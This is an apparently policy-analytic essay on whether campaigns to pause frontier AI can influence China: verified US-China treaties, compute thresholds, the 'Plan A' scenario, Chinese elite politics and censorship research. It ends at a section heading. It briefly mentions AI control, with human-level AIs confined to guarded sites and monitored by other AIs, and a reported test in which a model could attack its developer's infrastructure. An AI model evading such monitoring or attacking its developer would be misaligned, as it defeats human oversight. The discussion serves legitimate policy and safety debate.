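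Chinese companies have become more careful as well. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, Ma (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times that DeepSeek had adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, withheld some abilities of its new M4 model from the public version. But MiniMax's tests had shown that M4 could attack the company's own infrastructure, and that result may have done more to prompt its caution than any American law. The Cold War offers better examples of one rival copying another's restraint. An American rule that gave up much of the lead over China would need stronger evidence of influence than this, though a rule that shortens the lead by a few days can be worth having even if nobody in Beijing notices it.

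## The view that only a verified agreement with China will do

American campaigners can't lobby the Chinese government, so some want citizens to persuade Washington to offer Beijing an agreement in which both countries hold back and each can check on the other. American companies wouldn't have to slow down until Chinese companies did.

A campaign like this does little harm if it persuades the United States to offer an agreement and China refuses. The United States would have spent some diplomatic effort but kept its lead. The main risk is that an American government frightened enough to make the offer might slow down anyway after China refused. Otherwise, the objection to domestic advocacy becomes a question of why China would sign an agreement and why it would keep to it.

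### What the pause campaigners ask for

The best-known campaigners for a pause want an agreement that includes China. In its *FAQ*, PauseAI says that China would have to sign the treaty too, and should want to if the treaty also stopped its rivals. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter repeatedly proposes a joint pause to an opponent who keeps responding as if it would be unilateral.

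Alexander backs up the supporter with quotations. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky writes that the aim is to get enough major powers to declare that they are willing to stop, so that no country falls behind by stopping. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at recent pause protests, describes a sequence in which company leaders agree to pause if the others do, the United States and China then make the same conditional promise, and finally the rest of the world joins. He says he focuses on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down.

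PauseAI's position is more complicated than its FAQ suggests. In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI (2024) called for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and wrote that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", starting with the United States or even California. The group added that nobody would risk a competitive advantage for long unless others stopped too, which is why it wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty. Opponents are wrong to call a unilateral halt PauseAI's goal, but the group would welcome one as a start.

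Pacing the Frontier, a letter AI company employees signed in July 2026, acknowledged that no company or country would slow down alone, but this point was again overlooked. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the economist Christian Catalini responded, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?"

### Anthropic's conditional offer

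On 4 June 2026 Anthropic softened Amodei's January rejection of any substantial slowdown, saying that the world should be able to pause, as Scientific American reported. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described how far Claude had taken over the work of building its successors. It was already writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company put into use. They thought it would be good "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that safety research and society could keep up.

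Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop on the same conditions, and each would have to confirm that the others had stopped. Favaro and Clark cite the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles as proof that rivals can verify such commitments. But governments took decades to build that kind of verification system, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that the proposal could work only if both the United States and China took part.

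A single company could pause tomorrow, but Anthropic thinks this "accomplishes much less". Another company would take the lead, and governments and the public would be no closer to deciding how fast AI should advance.

Not everyone accepted this explanation. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a week earlier, and that a joint pause looked unlikely with three of the main developers preparing to sell shares. When the employees' letter appeared in July, a former Microsoft executive wrote of the companies involved: "They could just stop." The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had published its own view the day before Anthropic's statement, arguing that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must settle the rules.

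Anthropic is right that a competitor a few months behind would soon replace it if it paused alone. But its offer requires nothing of the company until somebody builds a verification system that doesn't yet exist. Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who judges, and they leave all of that open. If Anthropic filled in those terms and named the rivals it was waiting for, it would come much closer to the first of Krueger's steps.

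### A treaty to stop before superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

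They therefore want the treaty to cover the whole world, with the United States and China in charge. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body would run the system from day to day, and either country could veto its decisions.

The treaty would limit how much compute developers can use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

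| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The ban would cover training runs smaller than some that developers had already completed. DeepSeek used about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, three times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train one further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

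A limit on training does little if a country can hide its chips. Each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored site within 120 days. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and run permitted models on them.

Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 H100s to fit the training limits. Running efficiently, that many chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster of that size would be of little use to a country that wanted to cheat. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the upper limit in less than three hours. Inspectors would have to watch the big sites constantly, because a country could finish a prohibited training run there before other countries had time to meet.

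Better methods would undermine both limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the treaty's limit would have to fall from 16 chips to one within about two and a half years to give the same protection.

For this reason they would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips. Work on narrow uses such as drug discovery could continue. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, which they consider few enough for governments to interview and track.

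The halt would have no end date and might last decades. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign, so they sketch a path in six stages. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI and early research on verification. In the second stage they would set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems every year, and give notice of large training runs. In the third they would negotiate limits and try out inspections, and only in the fourth would the treaty take effect. The fifth stage is for solving the safety problems, and the sixth is for building superintelligence.

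This gives campaigners something to ask for before Beijing agrees to anything. Washington could fund research into chip monitoring, find out where the world's AI chips are, and avoid building secret data centres that would make a later agreement harder to verify.

But AI progress has already undermined one of the draft's assumptions. Scher and colleagues let people keep running old models because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to help much in creating superintelligence. They warned that once AI could do a large share of AI research, a treaty would have to control how people used models as well as how developers trained them. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by mid-2026, so the lighter rules may no longer be enough.

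### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects any such treaty to fall apart eventually, so it wants to use the time well while the treaty lasts. In July 2026 it published a scenario called Plan A. The group's *AI 2040* describes the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American government makes only good choices, while other governments pursue their own interests and cheat if it benefits them. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

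In the late 2020s, after a series of alarming advances, an American president proposes joint regulation and China accepts. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. They put all the chips in "whitesites", licensed data centres in each country that the other's auditors can inspect. The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The equipment for monitoring the sites doesn't exist yet, but Alexander expects it to take only a year or two to develop.

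After that point, American and Chinese companies continue training models under a shared limit on capabilities, which the two governments raise together. The governments pause development in the mid-2030s, when AI roughly matches the most brilliant humans. They use these systems for alignment research, keeping them inside guarded sites where other AIs monitor them.

By about 2040 the two governments are confident that their AIs are aligned, and they give the AIs final control of things like nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make ordinary policy. Development towards superintelligence restarts only after this handover. The project thinks superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

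Alexander gives several reasons not to wait longer. Arms agreements tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, did so in 2026. China might also have hidden the missing 1.5 per cent of chips, and the project calculates that a secret programme using them would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat. Chips and methods will keep improving until someone can train a dangerous model on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

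The two plans differ most on whether it is safe to build AI as clever as the cleverest people. Plan A depends on these systems to solve alignment, with guards and isolation in case they are untrustworthy. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could align or control early human-level AI well enough to rely on its safety research, so they would stop well before that point.

In an online discussion of Plan A, one member of the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, wrote that Plan S, a stricter alternative meant to delay superintelligence for much longer, "might even be better than Plan A". A reader complained that Plan A leaves researchers free to publish a method that would make superintelligence cheap. The reply was that Plan A does try to slow such progress, but a ban on sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant pointed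 out that if only the two governments knew of such a method, either could use it without the other finding out.

### Countries that stay outside

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies have the same fear about China, whose open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are catching up.

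A treaty that binds China would cover the most obvious place for AI work to move. It would still leave out everyone who hasn't joined, and the two plans treat these outsiders very differently.

Scher and colleagues would normally deny AI chips and the machines for making them to countries outside the agreement, so the reward for joining is being allowed to own AI chips. A country that kept working towards superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on its data centres. Members could leave with a year's notice, but they would have to give up their large chip clusters first and would still face the threat of force afterwards. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

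Plan A offers outsiders more and threatens them less. Countries that follow the rules would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth, though very little say in decisions. Alexander calls the offer "a nice gesture", because he thinks no other country could do much with AI anyway. That may be right as long as a handful of companies make all the best chips, but it would be wrong once a medium-sized country could afford to train its own models. Plan A gives that prospect as one of its reasons for hurrying.

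The threat of force is the weakest part of the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas bombing a Russian data centre would risk a nuclear response. They also acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They answer that a single superintelligence built outside their treaty would be as dangerous as a large nuclear exchange. A government that believed this might carry out the threat, but Moscow would know that a government with doubts probably wouldn't.

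### Who would hold the power

Belrose also opposes a pause that the whole world would obey, because she thinks the machinery for enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

Scher and colleagues agree that an authoritarian government could abuse parts of their treaty, such as the tracking of researchers and the concentration of chips in a few places. The agreement would also give a one-party state a veto over the world's AI rules. But they think the danger is greater without a treaty. A private company would probably build superintelligence first, and if the system obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control it. They add that the American government already inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and openness could limit abuse.

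Whether that reply succeeds depends on how soon superintelligence is likely to arrive. If it is a few years away, two governments watching each other look safer than ten people whom nobody is watching, but if it is fifty years away, the surveillance would bring little benefit. Another problem with Plan A is that its governments would control millions of genius-level AIs during the late 2030s. If one government turned the AIs against its own population, the other side's auditors might notice, but the agreement gives them no obvious reason to object.

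Belrose's remaining worry is that a pause would leave safety researchers testing their ideas on old models. This is a stronger objection to the draft treaty than to Plan A, which lets models improve until the mid-2030s. It also explains the appeal of what Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* calls a surgical pause, in which the leading developer waits until AI is about to become dangerous and then uses its whole lead to work on safety. Amodei's six months of care are a version of this. But nobody knows when AI is about to become dangerous, or exactly how large the lead is. Scher and colleagues would rather stop too early, because a dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists.

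### Why Beijing might refuse, or leave

A treaty that freezes AI favors the country that is ahead. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American companies would keep their better models, and China would have no right to use them without the owners' consent. Chinese chipmakers would have to stop improving their AI chips while still behind. China would therefore be agreeing to stay in second place for as long as the halt lasted.

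Alexander draws the opposite conclusion from China's position. He argues that a country losing a race should be glad of an enforced tie. The argument works well for Plan A, under which both countries advance subject to the same limit and anyone in the world can use the resulting models. It works badly for a freeze, so American negotiators who wanted one would probably have to offer China something in return, such as access to American models.

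The tie would end America's lead, so Washington may be as hard to persuade as Beijing. Scher and colleagues count that loss among the drawbacks of their treaty. Axios attributes about 40 per cent of the stock market to hopes for AI, and a treaty that dashed those hopes would hurt many voters. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement also doubted that politicians would ever connect AI risk with China policy as Plan A requires, and thought a worried government was more likely to take over the AI companies. Domestic advocates can at least work on changing minds in Washington.

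Anthropic and the AI Futures Project both expect China to negotiate because it is behind, although Anthropic wants America to keep its lead and Plan A would give up that lead in exchange for an agreement. If Chinese companies catch up before an agreement, Beijing will have much less to gain from one that offers a tie.

China might also sign and later leave. Plan A's common ceiling is supposed to keep either country from getting far enough ahead to be tempted to leave. The draft treaty would require a departing country to surrender its chips, but a great power could simply refuse, and the other would have to choose between racing and fighting. The Center for American Progress argues that a deal on pacing AI needs "mutual self-interest" rather than trust. That is less demanding, but both governments would have to keep fearing a loss of control more than they wanted to win. If Chinese leaders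 didn't feel that way, inspectors could warn Washington that the race had resumed but couldn't prevent it.

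## Who inside China can change government policy

No voter can remove China's leaders, but they can still lose power to their colleagues, and they still worry about crowds.

### The few people a leader needs

Political scientists use selectorate theory to work out whom a leader has to please. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate. An autocrat's winning coalition is often a handful of powerful people.

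Suppose a leader has $1,000, and spending it all on something public, such as cleaner air, would be worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100 in favours, which they would prefer to cleaner air. If she needs a hundred, each would get only $10 and would rather have the air. She does better by buying off her supporters only if she needs fewer than 50 of them.

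The size of the selectorate affects loyalty. If a leader needs ten supporters out of a selectorate of 100, a supporter who defects to a challenger has about a one in ten chance of a lasting place in the challenger's coalition. In a selectorate of 1,000, the chance is one in a hundred. Supporters who are so easy to replace tend to stay loyal, even to a leader who does little for them.

China's Communist Party had nearly 101.29 million members at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *CPC membership grows to over 101 million* (2026), but very few of them help choose its leaders. *China in Xi's "New Era"* (Shirk, 2018) identifies this "selectorate" as the roughly 200 full members of the Central Committee, whom the Party's constitution authorises to elect the top leaders. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) records that 162 full members attended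 the committee's meeting that October, or about one for every 625,000 Party members.

These 162 people probably have less power than the rules suggest. The committee held straw polls on future leaders in 2007 and 2012, and many people believe that Xi Jinping became the heir because he did better than Li Keqiang in the first. In 2017 Xi replaced the polls with interviews, and conducted 57 of them himself. Shirk reports that by then the Party's disciplinary body had punished almost 1.4 million members in five years, including 17 full members of the Central Committee. The purges have continued, and IANS's *China’s Fifth Plenum in global spotlight, concerns raised over 'purges'* (2026) reported "record low" attendance at the October meeting and the alleged expulsion of 33 officials. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* warns that selectorate theory is of doubtful use in countries where the formal institutions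 for changing leaders are missing or don't matter much. China has moved closer to being such a country under Xi.

The theory also doesn't explain China's record well. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, point out that it predicts a country like North Korea, where a narrow elite represses everyone else and does little for them. China's government is repressive, but it has also built schools and roads and presided over an enormous fall in poverty.

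Gallagher and Hanson offer two explanations. The first is that leaders fear revolt by people who have no formal say. Between 1997 and 2001, Chinese state companies laid off more than 30 million workers. The government expanded income support and often paid striking workers the wages they were owed, while arresting the strikes' organisers.

Their second explanation is that a coalition's makeup matters as well as its size. Deng Xiaoping, who led China's market reforms, brought more provincial officials into the political elite without enlarging it. These officials gained from growth and defended the reforms. By the same logic, AI policy will depend partly on whether the officials who rise under Xi owe their careers to building AI or to preventing accidents.

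### Courts, newspapers and foreign money

American campaigners who fail to persuade officials can sue, talk to a newspaper or raise money for the next election. In China, central or provincial Party authorities appoint the judges, according to Shirk, and in July 2015 the police detained about 300 lawyers for helping citizens defend their existing legal rights. In 2016 Xi told state news organisations to "make the Party their surname". Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives China 9 out of 100 overall and minus 2 out of 40 for political rights.

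Foreigners can't easily fill the gap. A law on foreign non-governmental organisations (NGOs) took effect on 1 January 2017. The Ministry of Public Security was its main drafter, according to NPC Observer, a website that tracks Chinese legislation. Foreign groups may not "engage in or finance" political activities in mainland China and must register with the police, according to the Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's English text of the law. ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* cites reports that the law would affect more than 7,000 groups. Fewer than 250 had registered to open offices by the end of September 2017.

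An American group campaigning to pause AI would break Chinese law if it paid for a sister campaign in Shanghai. The law is less restrictive toward foreign universities that cooperate with Chinese ones, so foreigners worried about AI can talk to Chinese scientists much more easily than they can organise Chinese citizens.

### What the censors remove

Chinese people criticise their government online, and a well-known study found that censors often let them. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) wrote software that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could get to them, and then checked repeatedly which posts had disappeared. They collected 3,674,698 posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and analysed a random sample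 of 127,283. Censors removed about 13 per cent of posts overall, usually within a day.

Online discussion tends to surge after an event. The researchers found 87 surges and compared the share of posts that censors removed during each one with the share removed on the same topic at other times. If the event was a protest, or involved people or causes that had brought crowds together before, the share removed rose by an average of 27 percentage points. It fell by 1 point when the subject was government policy and by 4 points for other news. Censors were no more likely to remove posts attacking the state than posts supporting it.

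Some of the heaviest censorship had little to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation led to panic buying in Zhejiang province, and censors removed posts about it. On a local website, they also removed posts praising Chen Fei, an environmentalist whom the central government supported. King and colleagues think they did this because he had a record of organising people.

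Their method couldn't detect posts that software blocked before publication or that people were too frightened to write. Other researchers disagree about the censors' aims. *Dilemma of Criticism* quotes a 2014 study by Tai, which concluded that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy.

The data also predate Xi, who took over in late 2012. Since then, Shirk writes, censors have driven critical voices off Weibo, a Chinese equivalent of Twitter, and the Party has banned media discussion of seven subjects, including press freedom and civil society. A Chinese professor can probably still write that an AI company is being reckless, but inviting readers to gather outside its offices would be far more dangerous.

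### A request for welfare in 2,103 counties

In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu tested whether the threat of collective action can also make officials more helpful. Around 2014, they posed as a man who needed welfare and wrote to county governments across China through the public forums on official websites.

The man wrote that he and his wife had lost their jobs and couldn't find work. They had to buy medicine for his sick mother and pay for their son's schooling. He had tried to apply for Dibao, China's minimum income payment, but his residential committee had told him he wasn't eligible. He asked the county's leader to help.

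The researchers randomly assigned each county one of four versions. The basic version ended there. In the second, the man added that people around him had the same problem, and that if the county couldn't help, "we'll try to figure out what we can do together". In the third, he said he would have to report the matter to higher officials. In the fourth, he described himself as a long-standing Party member who had always followed its leadership. The researchers checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days.

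| Version of the request | Requests posted | Replies | Replies as share of requests posted | Replies as share of all counties assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 519 | 166 | 32% | 23% |
| Threat to act together | 525 | 221 | 42% | 31% |
| Threat to tell higher officials | 531 | 215 | 40% | 30% |
| Claim of Party loyalty | 528 | 190 | 36% | 26% |

Both threats clearly raised the response rate. The effect of claiming loyalty was small enough to be due to chance, which suggests that ordinary Party membership doesn't give a person much influence over the government.

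Published accounts of the experiment give two different response rates for the basic request. The paper's abstract gives about a third of counties. *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens*, a summary by Pan and Xu on a University of California San Diego website, gives a third in its text but 23 per cent in its data. Both figures come from the same 166 replies. The researchers assigned the basic request to 717 counties but could post it in only 519, because the other 198 had no working forum. The higher figure leaves out those 198 counties, while the lower one counts them as failures to reply.

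The higher figure better reflects how officials treat the requests they receive, but the choice makes little difference to the main result. In a replication that Xu supervised, Wu finds that the threat to act together raised the response rate by 10.1 percentage points where requests got through, and by 7.7 points across all 2,869 counties.

Officials also handled the two threats differently. Where requests got through, the threat to act together raised the share of counties that answered in public from 21 to about 32 per cent. The threat to tell higher officials had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that officials threatened with collective action wanted to reassure a whole group of unhappy people, while those threatened with a complaint to their superiors wanted to keep bad news from spreading.

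This is weak evidence about national strategy. The man was asking for help under an existing welfare programme. A county official could answer him in a few minutes, and a helpful reply wouldn't deprive the army of a weapon or leave China behind the United States. The researchers also counted replies rather than payments. County officials have superiors to fear, but the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, does not.

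The system has probably become less open since then, too. The earlier, more fragmented Chinese state could be "surprisingly responsive to societal demands", according to *China's Governance in the New Era of Xi Jinping*, but Xi set out to fix that fragmentation.

### Smog and the end of zero-Covid

In at least two cases, national policy changed after a public outcry, the first over air pollution. From 2008 the American embassy in Beijing published hourly readings of PM2.5, particles small enough to get deep into the lungs. The city's own figures left out PM2.5. In late 2011 Pan Shiyi, a property developer, asked his millions of Weibo followers to vote on whether China should have a PM2.5 standard. Tens of thousands voted, most in favour, and the government adopted a standard in early 2012.

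In January 2013 the US embassy's air quality index for Beijing passed 700, on a scale meant to stop at 500, and even state newspapers called for action. That September the State Council, China's cabinet, told the region around Beijing to cut PM2.5 by 25 per cent by 2017. Beijing's annual average fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017.

Public anger over air pollution came before the policy, but it wasn't the only possible cause. The government had already cut sulphur dioxide emissions by about 14 per cent under its plan for 2006 to 2010. It also wanted to shrink oversized industries, which closing old steel mills and coal plants helped to do, and the leaders breathed Beijing's air themselves.

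The Chinese government kept control of public discussion of air pollution. In 2015 the journalist Chai Jing released *Under the Dome*, a documentary about smog that drew well over 100 million views within days. Censors removed it about a week later, although it supported the government's existing campaign against pollution.

There is better evidence that citizens can get pollution rules enforced. For *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues ran a nationwide experiment in which citizens reported companies that broke emission limits. Public complaints on social media reduced violations substantially, and by more than private complaints did. Regulators also tried harder when a complaint had more likes and shares. But the citizens were asking officials to enforce a rule that Beijing had already made.

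The second case is the end of zero-Covid, the policy of using mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns to stamp out every outbreak. On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese people blamed lockdown barriers for trapping the victims. Over the next few days, people protested in Shanghai, Beijing and many other cities, often holding up blank sheets of paper. Some in Shanghai called for Xi to step down. On 7 December the government dropped most testing requirements and let people with mild infections isolate at home.

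The protests alone may not explain the end of zero-Covid, because the policy was already failing. On 11 November, two weeks before the fire, the government had announced twenty measures to loosen it. By the end of the month China was reporting about 40,000 infections a day, a record, and local governments were running short of money for tests. In December, Mike Ryan of the World Health Organization said the restrictions had no longer been stopping the virus, which was spreading intensively before they ended.

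The protests may have brought forward the end of zero-COVID by some weeks. The government was certainly badly prepared for it. Xiao and colleagues (2023, JAMA Network Open) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 or over in the following two months. A government following its own timetable would presumably have vaccinated more old people first. But one would expect a hurried exit whether leaders feared the protests or had lost control of the virus, so the death toll isn't evidence for either explanation over the other.

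The Chinese public does, then, have some influence on national policy. Its influence seems greatest when millions of people suffer from the same problem at once, because they don't need an organisation to tell them they have a common complaint. People aren't suffering now from a possible future loss of control over AI. They might suffer together from mass unemployment caused by AI, but the layoffs of the 1990s suggest that the government would respond with payments and arrests before it gave up the technology. Slowing AI might also require China to fall behind a rival, which wasn't true of cleaning the air or ending lockdowns.

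### How companies and scholars softened an AI rule

Experts have had a clearer effect on Chinese AI policy than crowds have. China's internet regulator and chief online censor, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It accepted public comments until 10 May and published a much milder final version on 13 July.

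| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Developing and using generative AI products as well as offering them to the public | Services offered to the public in China, with an exemption for research and internal use |
| Training data | Companies must be able to guarantee that it is true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to make it more so |
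| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Forbidden content | Companies must retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't recur | Companies must act promptly, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No separate fine, only penalties under existing laws |

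No company could have obeyed the draft in full, because language models are trained on more text than anyone can check line by line, and they sometimes generate false statements.

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, describes how academics, think tank researchers and companies debate ideas and help to shape rules before the bureaucracy settles them. Chinese scholars and companies argued that the April draft's demands were unworkable and would hold back an industry that was already behind America's.

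Other parts of the government had reasons to agree with the scholars. The Cyberspace Administration issued the draft alone, but six more agencies signed the final version, including the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body. The economy was also recovering more slowly from zero-Covid than the government had hoped. So it is hard to say how much the scholars changed and how much the growth-minded agencies would have insisted on anyway.

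The final rules kept the requirements that mattered most to the Party. Companies still had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their models from producing content that could undermine the state. Those whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people still had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Critics could question whether a rule was practical, but not whether the Party should control chatbots' output.

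This shows that Chinese regulators will change a rule when experts explain that it can't work, which is partly encouraging for someone who wants China to be more careful. But those experts were asking for less regulation, and the leadership already wanted Chinese companies to catch up. A scientist who asked for a limit on the most powerful models would have to persuade the same economic agencies to accept slower growth.

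Scholars have had less success with a broader law. The State Council included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and two groups of academics published proposed drafts. The council left the law out of its 2025 plan.

### Who advises the leadership

Some of China's most respected AI scientists worry about catastrophe. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University computer scientist who won the Turing Award, his field's highest prize, has warned that AI could threaten human existence. Xi sent him a letter of praise in June 2024. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, has chaired a national expert committee on AI governance since 2019. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has sat on the same committee, has also warned about extinction.

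In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and America. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how Xue, Yao and others created it. The group won official support for a body that represents China abroad, which is easier than winning power over Chinese companies.

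Other advisers want to go faster. As a member of China's top political advisory body, Zhu Songchun has urged the government to treat artificial general intelligence like the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. He directs a state-backed institute in Beijing that works on the technology. *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?* (The Economist, 2024) described an elite divided between people like Zhu and people like Yao.

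Company founders also have access. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, attended a meeting with the premier in January 2025 and one with Xi in February. In April the Politburo held a study session on AI, where Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured. Xi called there for faster progress in chips and software and also for safe and controllable AI, so both camps could find support in his remarks.

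Outsiders can see who advises China's leaders but seldom which advice they follow. A leader may praise a scientist who is cautious about AI because he shares the scientist's concerns, or because the scientist is famous and trains excellent students. Advisers also need the leadership's goodwill, so unlike American scientists, they can't campaign publicly if it ignores them. But power is so concentrated that an adviser who convinced Xi might change policy faster than a successful campaign could in Washington.

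### What the Chinese public thinks of AI

Surveys suggest that Chinese people are among the most enthusiastic in the world about AI. In a 2024 poll by the market research company Ipsos, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos polls people online and warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and well-off than the general population. People who like AI products may also want rules for them.

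In April 2023, after an open letter in the West called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, Zeng's Center for Long-term AI asked 566 people in China about the proposal. Just over a quarter supported it, while about nine in ten wanted an ethics and safety framework for large AI models. The sample was not random and AI has changed a great deal since then, so the figures are mainly useful as a sign that Chinese respondents can distinguish between regulating AI and stopping it.

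More fundamentally, people may not tell pollsters what they think. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) compares two ways of asking about support for the Communist Party. When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of respondents expressed support. In a list experiment, respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones. Only some respondents' lists include the sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts shows how many people agree with it. By this method, support was between 50 and 70 per cent.

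Survey respondents in China probably answer questions about AI more honestly than questions about the Party, because criticising a chatbot is safer. But the government has made AI a national goal, and many respondents will know which answers it wants.

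## What pressure from abroad has achieved

Foreigners can't vote or organise in China, but for decades they have tried to change its government's behaviour by criticising it publicly, restricting trade with it and talking to its scientists. Some now propose threatening its data centres. Most of the past efforts concerned human rights or nuclear weapons, so they are indirect evidence of what pressure could achieve on AI.

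### The boomerang

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described how campaigners can get round a government that won't listen to them. A group facing repression at home sends its evidence to allies abroad, who persuade their own governments or an international body to put pressure on the group's government. Keck and Sikkink called this the boomerang effect.

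Argentina in the late 1970s is one example. Relatives of people the army had kidnapped told foreign human rights groups what was happening. The United States cut off military aid, the junta admitted a mission from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, and disappearances fell sharply. But by then the army had killed many of the opponents it was hunting.

Sikkink and Thomas Risse later developed the idea into a five-stage "spiral". A government represses its critics, denies doing so, makes small concessions to quieten complaints, accepts the rule in principle, and finally obeys it. A government can stop at any stage.

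Sikkink (2005), in *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition*, compares how open domestic and international institutions are to campaigners. The boomerang works where domestic institutions are closed but international ones are open. Where both are closed, she expects "diminished chances of activism".

AI is close to that last case. Campaigners can bring evidence of torture to the United Nations Human Rights Council, but no international body is responsible for hearing complaints that a Chinese company is training a dangerous model. The boomerang also starts with a domestic group that wants foreign help. Chinese AI safety organisations mostly do research and advise officials, and they would probably lose their access to officials if they openly asked foreign governments to pressure Beijing.

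### Why the Party prints foreign criticism

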